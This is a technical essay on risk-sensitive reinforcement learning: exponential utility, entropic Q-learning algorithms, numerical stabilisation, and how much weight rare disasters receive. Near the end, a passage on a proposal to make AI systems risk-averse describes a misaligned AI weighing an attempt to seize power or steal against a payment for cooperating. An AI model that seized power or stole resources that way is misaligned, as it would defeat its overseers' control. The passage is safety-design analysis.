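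The most important result for safety is that most players' fitted curves flattened as errors grew in either direction, so a large disappointment had less effect per unit than a small one. This shape matches the utility curve in prospect theory. But it gives very rare outcomes too little weight, whereas Shen and colleagues note that people usually overestimate low probabilities.

One of their illustrative functions, which has this shape, takes the square root of each error's size, keeps the sign and multiplies disappointments by 1.5. In the safe-or-risky example, for an agent that values the risky action at 0, an uneventful try is 1 better than expected and a fall is 89 worse. After the transformation, the fall counts only about 14 times as much as the uneventful try. The agent therefore gambles whenever the probability of disaster is below about 6.6%, whereas a risk-neutral agent gambles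 only below 1.1%. So a rule that fits human choices well and gives extra weight to every disappointment can still accept a higher risk of rare disasters than a rule that maximises the average.

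## Learning exponential values from samples

The nested exponential objective is hard to learn from single transitions because of where the average stands in its equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/β) × ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) × e^(−β × max Q(s′, a′))

The average over next states sits inside a logarithm, so one observed next state yields only the ordinary Q-learning target.

Averaging a batch of outcomes before taking the logarithm reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. For the gamble that loses 100 with probability 0.01, whose entropic value at β = 0.1 is −54.0, the estimate averages −1 with one outcome per batch, −7.4 with ten and −36.4 with a hundred. About 37% of batches of a hundred contain no loss, and the estimate is then 0. By Jensen's inequality, the bias is always upward, which makes risky actions look safer than they are to an agent that is supposed to avoid disasters.

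### Learning the exponential itself

One way to avoid the problem is to store the exponential of the value instead of the value itself, and take the logarithm only at the end. Howard and Matheson's planning equation uses these exponential scores, and its outermost operation is the average over next states. A single transition therefore gives an unbiased sample of the right-hand side, if the next states' scores are correct.

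Vivek Borkar's *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) turned this idea into a learning algorithm for finite Markov chains and proved that it converges with probability 1. The setting was the certainty equivalent per step in a task without discounting. As Noorani and colleagues set out, the equation there is an eigenvalue problem:

λ × W(s) = min over a of { e^(−βr(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × W(s′) }

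The learner has to find the number λ as well as the scores W, and the certainty equivalent per step is −(1/β) × ln λ. This criterion treats permanent disasters differently from a discounted criterion. In the safe-or-risky example, an agent that keeps gambling eventually receives −10 at every step for ever, so its long-run average is −10 however late the fall comes, and even a risk-neutral agent would play safe.

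Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to tasks that restart after H steps, with unknown transition probabilities and rewards between 0 and 1. For each state, action and step, the agent averages

e^(−β × (r + V(s′)))

over all its past visits, where V(s′) is its current estimate for the next step. It then subtracts a bonus from this average. The bonus makes poorly known actions look better than the data suggest, so the agent tries them. It shrinks as visits accumulate, and also towards the end of the episode, when less reward is at stake. Finally the agent takes the logarithm and chooses the action with the highest value.

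This design was meant to limit regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over all episodes. An earlier bound contained the factor e^(βH²), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1 and H = 20. This factor arose because the earlier analysis tracked errors in the values, which could grow by a factor of up to e^(βH), or about 7.4, at each of the 20 steps. Fei and colleagues instead tracked errors in the exponentials, which grow by a factor of at most e^β, or about 1.11, per step. This removes the e^(βH²) factor and leaves a smaller exponential factor of about 3.2. The guarantee depends on restarts, since a disaster in this setting can ruin at most one episode.

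Discounting complicates the stored exponential. Let x(s, a) be e^(−(β/γ) × Q(s, a)). Multiplying a value by γ means raising its exponential to the power γ, so the nested equation becomes

x(s, a) = e^(−(β/γ) × r(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [min x(s′, a′)]^γ

The average is again on the outside. Thoppe and colleagues use this for what they call the one-timescale algorithm. After each transition it computes a target and moves one entry of the table part of the way towards it:

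target = e^(−(β/γ) × r) × [min x(s′, a′)]^γ

x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + α × (target − x(s, a))

In the safe-or-risky example with β = 0.1, the bad state has a score of about 66,900 and the ordinary state a score of 1. A fall produces a target of 19,710, and an uneventful try produces 0.895. The probability-weighted average of these targets is 198.0, and −9 × ln 198.0 is −47.59, the correct value of the risky action. The rule is the same as the outcome route that Pereira Neto tested, so it has the same tolerance for single large losses.

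A variant that multiplies instead of adding, replacing x with x^(1−α) × target^α, learns risk-neutral values at any β, because its logarithm is exactly the ordinary Q-learning update and β cancels out. Although the variant keeps the numbers in a moderate range and seems to suit an equation full of powers and products, Thoppe and colleagues reject it because the sampled logarithm has the wrong average.

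### Tracking the inner average with a second estimate

The other way round the problem is to keep the Q-values and give the inner average a table of its own. Call its entries g(s, a). After each transition, the two-timescale algorithm of Thoppe and colleagues makes two updates:

g(s, a) ← g(s, a) + α_fast × ( e^(−(β/γ) × r − β × max Q(s′, a′)) − g(s, a) )

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α_slow × ( −(γ/β) × ln g(s, a) − Q(s, a) )

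The first update applies to the state and action just visited, and the second to every entry of the table. The Q-values change slowly enough that g averages over many transitions while they stay almost constant.

Suppose the risky action starts with Q = 0 and g = 1, and the agent falls at once. With a fast step of 0.1, g jumps to about 1,970, whose logarithm corresponds to a value of −68.3. With a slow step of 0.01, Q falls only to −0.68, whereas the one-timescale method would have moved it to −68.3 immediately. The second table makes the estimates steadier, but the agent reacts much less to its first disaster.

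The fast step size must also shrink over time. If it stayed at 0.1, the effect of each fall on g would mostly fade within a few dozen tries, and the logarithm of g would be low between falls. Q would then settle at about −21 instead of −47.6. This is the same bias as before, now caused by noise in g. The convergence theorem therefore requires both step sizes to shrink at the usual rates, and the ratio of the slow one to the fast one to go to zero.

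### Convergence and its speed

The nested equation is a contraction in the Q-values, so the proof for the two-timescale method is fairly standard once g tracks its target. The proof for the one-timescale method is harder because the equation for x is a contraction only when the distance between two tables is measured as the largest difference between their logarithms, whereas the update adds and subtracts the scores themselves.

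Thoppe and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the table with multiples of the correct one. If every score is at most 100 times its correct value, every average target is at most 100^0.9, or about 63, times the correct value. The same argument gives a lower bound. The largest and smallest ratios of score to correct value are therefore both drawn towards 1, and the table converges with probability 1.

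Their May 2026 paper gave convergence speeds for the two-timescale method only when transitions are drawn independently, and for the other method only when the table has a single entry. In August, Naskar and colleagues extended the analysis to an agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience under a fixed policy. After n updates, the expected error of either method is at most a constant times 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This is the usual rate for learning from noisy samples, and it means that reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data.

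In both results, the designer can choose step sizes without knowing the transition probabilities. The two-timescale method can use b/(n + 1) for the slow step, with b above 1/(1 − γ), and ln(n + 1)/(n + 1) for the fast one. For the one-timescale method, the designer uses larger steps and averages all the tables produced along the way. That version also assumes a single best action in each state.

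When losses are large, the constants matter more than the rate. In the safe-or-risky example at β = 0.1, the bounds on the scores run from e^(−11.1) to e^(11.1), a ratio of 4.5 billion. The one-timescale error bound contains the square of this ratio under a square root, so it is uninformative until the agent has made far more than 10¹⁹ updates. This is partly because the theorem measures the relative error of the scores, and a score that is far too low has a relative error close to 100% even after a large improvement. The algorithm may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

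The theorems also assume that the agent keeps returning to every state and action. In the safe-or-risky example, the agent never leaves the bad state, so somebody has to reset it each time it gets there. Naskar and colleagues allow such resets, which are easy in a simulator. When a disaster is irreversible, the theorems don't apply to learning in the real environment.

Naskar and colleagues also checked whether the learned policies were cautious, which the earlier paper had not done. Their agent crossed a 4-by-12 grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −30 for a fall. The probability of slipping was 0.02 in the row next to the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and 0 in the top row. They trained each method for 500 episodes with ten random seeds.

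Risk-neutral Q-learning preferred the short route beside the cliff. With β = 0.0001, the one-timescale method behaved similarly. With β = 10, both methods preferred routes farther from the edge, and the one-timescale method gave more consistent results across seeds.

The two settings are close to the extremes, so the test doesn't show how the methods behave in between. At β = 10, one extra unit of loss multiplies the score by about 67,000, which makes the agent nearly a worst-case agent. The comparison of the methods' consistency is also uncertain, because the two timescales were barely separate. The fast step size was (n + 1)^(−0.51) and the slow one was (n + 1)^(−0.52). After 500,000 steps, the maximum allowed in training, the slow step size was still 88% of the fast one.

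### Scores that overflow or vanish

Exponential values can also grow too large to store. Neural networks usually work in single precision, where the largest number is about 3 × 10³⁸, or e^88.7. In the safe-or-risky example, the score of the bad state is 66,900 at β = 0.1 but about 2 × 10⁴⁸ at β = 1, which is too large for single precision. Double precision extends the range to about e^710, which the same score exceeds once β is above 6.4.

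Training can fail well before a number reaches these limits. Suppose β = 0.1 and a network estimates a return of −90 when the correct figure is −100. The scores are 8,103 and 22,026, so the squared error is about 190 million. If it estimates 90 when the correct figure is 100, the scores are 0.000123 and 0.000045, and the squared error is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Both estimates are off by 10 units of return, but a step size small enough for the first error would leave the second almost uncorrected.

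A risk-averse network trained to predict exponentials directly gets huge gradients (the corrections to its parameters) in tasks with large losses, and tiny ones in tasks with large gains. Granados and Pacheco (2026) showed this in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* using CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained networks with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. In the risk-averse runs, the scores and gradients were almost zero. In the risk-seeking runs, they were orders of magnitude larger than those of an ordinary Q-learning network. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy.

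### An actor-critic that works in logarithms

Granados and Pacheco propose an actor-critic method to avoid these failures. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates their values. The critic outputs the score's logarithm, which equals −β times the value, so the network never has to represent the exponential.

The training error still compares exponentials, because the average must stay outside the logarithm. Let x now stand for the critic's output and y for its target, both in logarithms. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to

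e^x × (e^x − e^y) = e^(x + max(x, y)) × f

times the gradient of the output. The factor f always lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 − e^(y−x) when x is at least y, and e^(x−y) − 1 otherwise. All the dangerous growth is now in the first exponential, and the algorithm limits it in two steps. It first subtracts a constant from the exponent of every transition in the current batch. For a risk-averse agent, this constant is the smallest exponent in the batch. It then clips what remains to a fixed interval, from −5 to 5 in the robot experiments, as Granados and Pacheco list among their settings.

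Subtracting a constant from every exponent in a batch preserves the transitions' relative weights, but clipping can change them. For a risk-averse agent, the shifted exponents start at 0 and are clipped at 5, so every weight lies between 1 and e⁵, or about 148. A disaster can therefore count at most about 148 times as much as the transition with the smallest weight, however large the loss.

The safe-or-risky example shows the effect of clipping, assuming β = 0.1 and a critic that can fit each action separately. When the estimate for the risky action is 0, a fall should have a weight of about 7,300, but clipping reduces it to 148. Without clipping, the agent would gamble only if the probability of disaster were below about 1 in 77,000. Clipping raises that threshold to about 1 in 1,560, and making the disaster worse no longer lowers it. At the original probability of 0.01, clipping raises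 the estimated value of gambling from −43.1 to −5.6. The agent still plays safe at that probability, but the weight of a loss no longer grows without limit, which is the property that made exponential utility attractive for catastrophes.

The method builds on TD3, a standard algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their values, because networks tend to overestimate. A risk-averse critic outputs −β times the value, so the lower value corresponds to the larger output. Granados and Pacheco therefore take the maximum output for risk-averse agents and the minimum for risk-seeking ones. The pseudocode in another version of the paper takes the minimum in both cases, which would make a risk-averse agent use the more optimistic critic.

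The actor follows the gradient of the critic's value with respect to the action. Earlier methods multiplied the update for a whole run by its exponentiated return, so a few runs could dominate training. Granados and Pacheco prove that the exact gradient for a deterministic policy does not need this factor. It resembles the risk-neutral gradient, except that it weights states by how often they would occur under the pessimistically reweighted transition probabilities.

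The algorithm replaces these weights with the frequencies in a store of past experience and drops a term that is hard to estimate. A second theorem shows that this approximation still improves the policy if the policy is stored as a table and the step is small enough, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks. Unlike the exact gradient, the approximation also gives no extra weight to the states that lead to disaster.

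### Tests on a grid, a pendulum and simulated robots

With the normalised and clipped gradients, the critic learned optimal policies on CartPole at all four values of β. CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, so this experiment tests numerical stability rather than caution.

Granados and Pacheco first used a table instead of a neural network, to study the exponential equation on its own. The agent had to cross a 10-by-10 grid with a cliff. With probability 0.2, it moved to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. Each move gave a reward of −1, and a fall gave −10 and ended the episode. After 50,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.85, agents with β = 1 took a longer path away from the cliff. Risk-seeking agents walked along the edge, and agents with a small β behaved as if risk-neutral.

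At β = 10, the estimated values exploded and the agent never reached its goal. Granados and Pacheco attribute this to numerical instability, but the criterion itself may have contributed. The imaginary opponent behind exponential utility incurs a penalty of (1/β) × ln(1/p) to make an event of probability p certain. If each of four neighbouring squares is equally likely, a push in a particular direction has probability 0.05. At β = 10, the opponent can force that push for a penalty of about 0.3, while the agent's penalty for each step of delay is 1. Even with perfect arithmetic, such an agent would assign similar values to heading for the goal and wandering in safety.

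The next test used an inverted pendulum, a continuous version of CartPole. The reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 1 whenever the cart was more than 0.01 to the right of the centre. Over five seeds, Granados and Pacheco found that their agent avoided this zone with β = 1 and sought it out with β = −1, earning high returns in both cases. The earlier actor-critic of Noorani and colleagues, which learns the exponential directly, had numerical problems, earned low returns and was neither clearly risk-averse nor clearly risk-seeking.

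The main tests used three robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: a swimmer, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The robots earned reward for speed in either direction, so each could choose a side. One side had a zone with noise that had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 for the swimmer and half-cheetah, and 7 for the ant. Each algorithm trained for a million steps with ten seeds.

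| Algorithm | What it penalises | Result compared with Granados and Pacheco's method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Gini deviation | Spread of returns, measured by typical differences between them | Similar average return overall |
| Mean-variance policy iteration | Variance of the rewards at each step | Similar on the swimmer and half-cheetah, worse on the ant |
| Noorani and colleagues' actor-critic | Exponential utility, learned without stabilisation | Worse on all three |

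Robots trained with the new method also stayed out of the noisy zones most of the time. The new method has much the same goal as the earlier exponential actor-critic, so the comparison between them is good evidence that stabilisation matters.

The experiments provide very little evidence about rare disasters, because the noise arrives at every step inside the zone and no single sample is catastrophic. A robot that spends a hundred steps there has seen a hundred samples of the danger. The noise is also normally distributed, so the tests can't distinguish exponential utility from a simple penalty on variance. A variance-based method did about as well on two of the three robots.

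Granados and Pacheco also used small values of β for the robots, choosing among 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.05. With a standard deviation of 10, these make one step in the noisy zone as unattractive as a certain loss of 0.125, 0.5 or 2.5, respectively. That is enough to make a robot choose the quiet side when both sides give the same average reward.

Granados and Pacheco acknowledge three limits of their method. The exponential function is inherently unstable, and their remedies may not be enough in every setting. The designer has to tune β for each task. The method also has no regret guarantee.

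### When the dynamics change after training

Noorani and colleagues tested a different benefit, robustness to an environment that differs from the one used in training. This is the practical counterpart of the guarantee against a wrong model. They studied the actor-critic that served as a baseline for the robots and a version of REINFORCE. REINFORCE waits until an episode ends, then adjusts the probability of each action according to the return that followed. In the risk-averse version, every action taken becomes less likely in proportion to e^(−β × return), so the probability falls most for actions followed by poor returns.

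On CartPole, each agent trained for 2,000 episodes with a pole of length 0.5, using small networks of 16 neurons. It then ran for 1,000 test episodes with poles between 0.2 and 0.8 long. The results, from ten repetitions of the whole procedure, include the average return and the mean of the worst tenth of returns.

At the original pole length, the average returns did not differ significantly. With longer poles, the worst tenth of the risk-neutral actor-critic's returns fell steadily, while those of the risk-averse versions, with β of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, fell much less. The risk-neutral actor-critic needed 5,000 training episodes to reach similar performance. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing upwards, the agents trained with a first link of length 1 and were tested on lengths from 0.7 to 1.3. The risk-averse actor-critic was more robust only to small changes in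 length.

In a third task, the agent had to land a spacecraft in wind. Training used a wind strength of 5, and testing used 10 and 15. The risk-averse agent learned a nearly optimal policy, while the risk-neutral one learned no usable policy. This result shows a difference in learning rather than robustness, because the risk-neutral agent failed before the wind changed.

Caution doesn't seem to be the main reason for these gains. Risk-seeking agents also improved on the risk-neutral ones in several tests, though usually by less. The values of β were also tiny. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 all returns lie between 0 and 100. At β = 0.001, the entropic value of any policy is then within 1.25 of its average return, a difference that can hardly change which policy is best.

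A more likely explanation is that the exponential makes training easier. Noorani and colleagues point out that its power series contains the ordinary return plus other terms that act like a baseline, a quantity subtracted from returns to reduce noise. They also chose learning rates by inspecting the learning curves, which makes small differences between algorithms harder to interpret.

The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the pole experiment either. CartPole's physics is deterministic, so a longer pole leads to next states that were impossible in training, which makes the relative entropy infinite. The agents may well be more robust to such changes, but the evidence for this has to come from the experiment.

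Noorani and colleagues advise choosing β as close to zero as possible while it still has an effect, because large values push the updates towards the limits of machine precision. This is sensible for stable training but conflicts with protecting against rare disasters, because an agent with β very close to zero is nearly risk-neutral.

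## How much weight a rare disaster receives

If the agent knows every probability exactly, each method has a break-even probability of disaster, below which the agent takes the risky action and above which it plays safe. In the safe-or-risky example, playing safe for ever is worth 0, so the risky action is also worth 0 at the break-even probability p.

For the average, p is 1 in 90, as before. Under the κ rule, an uneventful try at break-even is 1 better than expected and a fall is 89 worse. The two sides balance when

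(1 − κ) × (1 − p) × 1 = (1 + κ) × p × 89

At κ = 0.9, p is 1 in 1,692. Under the nested exponential objective of Thoppe and colleagues, the risky action is worth 1 + 0.9 × ρ, where ρ is the entropic value of losing 100 with probability p. This is zero when ρ is −1.11, which gives

p = (e^(1.11β) − 1) / (e^(100β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, p is 0.1175/22,025, or about 1 in 187,000. The table gives the same calculation for a milder and a more severe disaster.

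| Method | Bad state worth −10 | Bad state worth −100 | Bad state worth −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 9 | 1 in 90 (0.011) | 1 in 180 |
| κ = 0.9 | 1 in 153 | 1 in 1,692 (0.0006) | 1 in 3,402 |
| κ = 0.99 | 1 in 1,593 | 1 in 17,712 (0.00006) | 1 in 35,622 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.1 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 187,000 (0.0000053) | 1 in 4.1 billion |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row meets Neuneier and Mihatsch's opening demand that an agent should avoid even very rare disasters.

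### Linear and exponential weights

Doubling the loss from 100 to 200 roughly halves the thresholds for the average and the κ rule, and divides the exponential threshold by about 22,000.

The κ rule multiplies the weight of a bad outcome relative to a good one by at most (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), which is 19 at κ = 0.9. This multiplier doesn't grow with the size of the loss, so a loss twice as large counts only twice as much.

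Exponential utility has no such cap. It multiplies the weight of a loss L by e^(βL) relative to a harmless outcome. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 for a loss of 100 and 485 million for a loss of 200. The same formula adds much less weight to small losses. If the bad state is worth −10, the exponential agent accepts a 1 in 15 chance of disaster, while the agent with κ = 0.9 accepts only 1 in 153. The two agents' thresholds are equal at a loss of about 45.

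Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, turn this difference into a formal test. A criterion is sensitive to large losses if it rejects every gamble with some chance of loss once the stakes are scaled up far enough. They prove that a criterion whose values scale with the stakes can pass only by rejecting all such gambles at any stakes, however small. The κ rule's values scale in this way. At κ = 0.9 the agent accepts a coin toss that wins 20 or loses 1, so it also accepts one that wins 20 million or loses 1 million. The exponential agent with β = 0.1 accepts the small toss too, but it refuses any coin toss that could lose more than about 6.9, however much it could win.

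Herdegen and colleagues also give a condition for values v that solve E[u(X − v)] = 0, the equation behind every rule that transforms prediction errors. If u is concave for gains, the value passes the test exactly when the ratio |u(−x)|/u(x) tends to infinity as x grows. The κ rule fails because its ratio stays at 19. The exponential version passes because transformed gains level off while transformed losses keep growing.

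This conflicts with the convergence theorem of Shen and colleagues, which requires the slope of u to stay between two positive numbers. A function that meets this requirement can weight losses at most a fixed number of times as heavily as gains, so it fails the test. In a task with bounded rewards, the conflict is harmless in principle because the errors never reach the straight lines that Shen and colleagues put at the ends of the exponential.

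### Every finite setting accepts some risk

Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, discuss an experiment that Olivier Chanel ran in 1998 and again in 2009. Participants imagined being offered $220,000 to swallow one pill from a pile of a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly. In 1998 about half accepted. Some of those who declined said they would refuse at any probability of death.

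No increasing utility function can produce that last answer if it gives death a finite score. As the probability of death shrinks to zero, expected utility approaches the utility of being alive and $220,000 richer, which is higher than the utility of refusing. With exponential utility and a life valued at $2 million, the threshold follows from the formula for the safe-or-risky example, without the discounting:

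p = (e^(220,000β) − 1) / (e^(2,000,000β) − 1)

At β = 0.00001 per dollar, this is about 1 in 60 million. Raising β by 58% lowers it about 30,000-fold, to roughly 1 in 2 trillion, but no finite β makes it zero. The κ rule has the same limitation for any κ below 1.

Chichilnisky's remedy is to score a choice as λ times expected utility plus (1 − λ) times the utility of the catastrophic outcome, so the second term depends on the catastrophe but not on its probability. With a life valued at $3 million and linear utility, a person refuses the pill at every probability if λ is below about 0.93.

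The safe-or-risky example needs much less weight on the catastrophe. An agent considering whether to gamble once and then play safe will refuse, however unlikely the catastrophe, if the worst outcome has a weight of just over 1 in 90. This comes close to the guarantee that Neuneier and Mihatsch asked for, but it brings back the main fault of the worst-case criterion. When the catastrophe term dominates and every useful action has some remote chance of the same disaster, the agent can no longer use probability to choose between a remote danger and an even more remote one.

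The refusals in the experiment are also weak evidence that people want such a criterion, because someone who hears that one pill in a billion is deadly may not believe the number.

### Small risks taken repeatedly

A disaster that is very unlikely at any one step can become likely over the life of an agent. With β = 0.1, the agent gambles at every step if the probability of disaster is 1 in 200,000. The chance that it has fallen into the bad state is about 5% after 10,000 steps, 63% after 200,000 and 99.3% after a million. At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days.

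The agent accepts this because the chance of a fall within its effective horizon of 10 steps is only 1 in 20,000. To keep the total risk over a million steps below 1%, the designer would have to calculate the per-step limit, 1 in 100 million, and choose a setting that enforces it. In the example, that requires β = 0.168 or κ = 0.999998.

A longer horizon greatly lowers the exponential threshold. With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, the bad state is worth −1,000, because the agent counts more of its future losses. The threshold at κ = 0.9 falls from 1 in 1,692 to 1 in 18,792. At β = 0.1 it falls from 1 in 187,000 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is effectively zero. Changing the discount factor without adjusting β therefore almost entirely changes how the agent responds to the same disaster.

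### What a given β guarantees

A designer would rather choose a tolerable probability than a value of β, which has no obvious meaning. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, connect the two with a standard inequality, Chernoff's bound. Let R be the return. Whenever R is −L or worse, e^(−βR) is at least e^(βL), so

probability that R is −L or worse ≤ E[e^(−βR)] / e^(βL)

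If the agent can secure a return of 0 by playing safe, it will only choose a policy for which the average on the right is at most 1. The probability of losing L or more is then at most e^(−βL). At β = 0.1 and L = 100, this is about 1 in 22,000, however large the possible gains are. To guarantee a probability of at most p, the designer can set

β = (1/L) × ln(1/p)

which gives 0.138 for a loss of 100 and one chance in a million. The bound applies to the static objective, and also to the nested one, because a policy's nested value is never above its static value. In a discounted task, however, it limits only the discounted loss, so it doesn't rule out the near-certain disaster of the previous example.

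Marthe and colleagues also show how to avoid choosing β in advance. In a task with a fixed end and known probabilities, the best policy changes at only finitely many values of β. Their algorithm finds these values approximately and computes the policies between them. The designer then calculates the probability of a bad outcome under each policy and picks the policy with the lowest probability.

The test case was a shop that could stock up to 10 items and faced random demand over 10 periods. The best of the 20 available policies had about a 1 in 79,000 chance of earning less than a quarter of the highest average profit, compared with 1 in 9,000 for the risk-neutral policy. The chance of earning less than half fell proportionally less, from 0.57% to 0.33%.

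A policy that also tracked past profits could have reduced the first probability to about 1 in 1.6 million, so exponential utility provided only part of the available protection. The result is encouraging for Marthe and colleagues' procedure, but the danger in this task was a run of poor sales rather than a single catastrophic event.

### The β needed to refuse a loss, and its price

Suppose an action brings a sure gain g and a probability p of losing L. At break-even, p × (e^(βL) − 1) equals e^(βg) − 1. If the gain is small compared with 1/β, the right-hand side is approximately βg. Writing k for βL and dividing both sides by pk gives

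(e^k − 1)/k = g/(pL)

The right-hand side is the gain divided by the expected loss. A risk-neutral agent accepts whenever this ratio is above 1. An exponential agent refuses if k is large enough, and the required k grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the ratio.

The same β also penalises ordinary variation. For normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation σ, the penalty is exactly βσ²/2. The table shows this penalty for L = 100.

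| Gain ÷ expected loss | β needed to refuse | Penalty for noise with σ = 2 | Penalty for noise with σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.18 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.166 | 0.33 | 33 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.239 | 0.48 | 48 |

At β = 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 20 lowers an action's value by 20 points. The agent would turn down an action that earns 19 points more on average than a guaranteed alternative, even if the noise had nothing to do with disaster. With a standard deviation of 2, the penalty is only 0.2. Extra protection against rarer disasters increases the penalty fairly slowly, since a million-fold increase in the ratio, from 1,000 to a billion, multiplies the penalty by only 2.6.

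The κ rule's penalty for noise is proportional to the standard deviation instead of its square. At κ = 0.9 it is 2.3 for the smaller noise and 23 for the larger. The agent needs κ = 0.99982 to refuse a one-in-a-million risk of disaster in the safe-or-risky example, and this raises the penalties to 6.2 and 62. With exponential utility, the agent refuses the same risk at β = 0.119, with penalties of 0.24 and 24. Exponential utility therefore gives the same protection here with a smaller penalty for noise, especially when ordinary variation is small.

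### Fitting β to a known worst loss

A defender of exponential utility can reply that a designer who knows the worst possible loss can fit β to it and leave everyday decisions almost unchanged. Blasco and Chichilnisky's figures support this reply. They found that exponential utility could explain indifference to the pill offer at realistic values of life, between $1.7 million and $7 million, where a risk-neutral person would have to value their life at $220 trillion. They then applied β = 0.00001 to a coin toss that pays $100 or $200, and the agent valued the toss at less than two cents below its average of $150.

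They had also fitted a power function to the pill offer, but it valued the toss at only $110.30, and they judged it too risk-averse. This test of the power function is unfair because it counts the value of life as wealth in the pill problem but starts from zero wealth in the coin toss. Exponential utility avoids this problem because choices under it don't depend on wealth.

A suitable β exists for the coin toss because a life valued at $2 million is 40,000 times the toss's standard deviation of $50. In the safe-or-risky example with noise of 20, the loss is only 5 times the standard deviation, so any β that makes the agent refuse the risk of a very rare disaster also penalises the noise heavily.

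A β that gives a sensible answer for the worst loss can give strange ones for losses half as large or smaller. With β = 0.00001, the agent refuses a fair coin toss between losing $70,000 and winning any amount, even a billion dollars. But in exchange for a sure $220,000, it accepts about a 1 in 2,700 chance of losing $1 million, and only about a 1 in 60 million chance of losing $2 million.

The same issue arises in a proposal to train AI systems to have exponential utility over their own resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that a misaligned system with this utility would prefer a modest, likely payment to a risky attempt to seize power. With β = 0.01 per dollar, a 51% chance of $394 outweighs a 50% chance of controlling everything. With β = 0.000001, the system is almost risk-neutral about sums around $1,000, and the payment needed rises to about $3.94 million, which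 is still affordable according to the paper.

Forethought also warns against setting the coefficient β too high. An extremely cautious system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A system with β = 0.01 would cooperate, but above about β = 0.072 it would steal. More risk aversion isn't always safer, because a small gain from bad behaviour may be the surest option available.

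Automatic tuning is unlikely to determine how much weight a rare disaster should receive. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues, 2024) uses a bandit algorithm, which tries several settings and favours those that do well, to choose the degree of pessimism during training. If no disaster happens in those trials, they provide no direct evidence that more caution is worthwhile.

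### Disasters that the reward misses or caps

Fitting β to the worst loss works only if that loss appears in the reward. Suppose a simulation ends when the agent falls into the bad state, with no further reward or penalty. The bad state is then worth 0, while the risky action gives an immediate reward of 1. Every method in the table, including the worst-case criterion, therefore chooses the risky action at every probability of disaster, and changing the risk parameter doesn't help because the loss is missing from the reward.

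Designers sometimes limit the size of rewards and penalties to make training more stable. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes how DQN, which combined Q-learning with a deep neural network, clipped all rewards in Atari games to between −1 and 1 so that one set of training parameters could work across many games. The paper replaces clipping with Pop-Art, which adaptively rescales the quantities the network learns. It reports that performance fell in some games without clipping, because restoring the true rewards changes the problem.

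The practice has spread beyond games. *LongR* (2026), which trains language models to reason over long texts, tests a floor of −1 on a reward that otherwise has no lower limit. The floor raised the overall benchmark score from 36.23 to 36.98. Capping can help when extreme values are mostly a nuisance, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that in applications such as healthcare or drone control it can hide important trade-offs, because it removes information about magnitude.

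In the safe-or-risky example, clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes the bad state's reward from −10 to −1 per step, which makes the state's value −10. The reward of 1 for gambling stays the same. At β = 0.1, the exponential agent's break-even probability rises from 1 in 187,000 to 1 in 15, so it gambles at the original disaster probability of 1 in 100. An agent with κ = 0.9 still plays safe, because its threshold rises only to 1 in 153. Exponential utility responds most strongly to the severity of a disaster, so its protection weakens the most when the reward understates that severity.

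### Losses without a clear maximum

Some kinds of disaster have no natural worst case that a designer could use to set β. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews evidence that many losses follow power laws. Under a simple power law, the probability that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−a), where a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail, and when a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. The studies cited in the paper estimate indices between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses.

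The exponential average is infinite for every power law and every positive β, because e^(βx) eventually grows faster than any power of x shrinks. An agent would reject any action that carries a risk of this kind, however small its probability. If every available action carries such a risk, all of them are worth minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

Real losses are finite, as Chen and Wang acknowledge, but infinite-mean models often fit the data better. Chen and Wang warn that imposing a bound or a lighter tail can give unstable or misleading results. Exponential utility is an extreme case of this problem. The table shows the value, under different caps, of a loss that is always at least 1 and has a tail index of 1.5, the top of the range for earthquakes.

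| Largest loss allowed | Average | Value at κ = 0.9 | Entropic value at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.80 | −10.4 | −33 |
| 200 | −2.86 | −11.1 | −121 |
| 1,000 | −2.94 | −12.1 | −897 |
| No limit | −3.00 | −13.0 | minus infinity |

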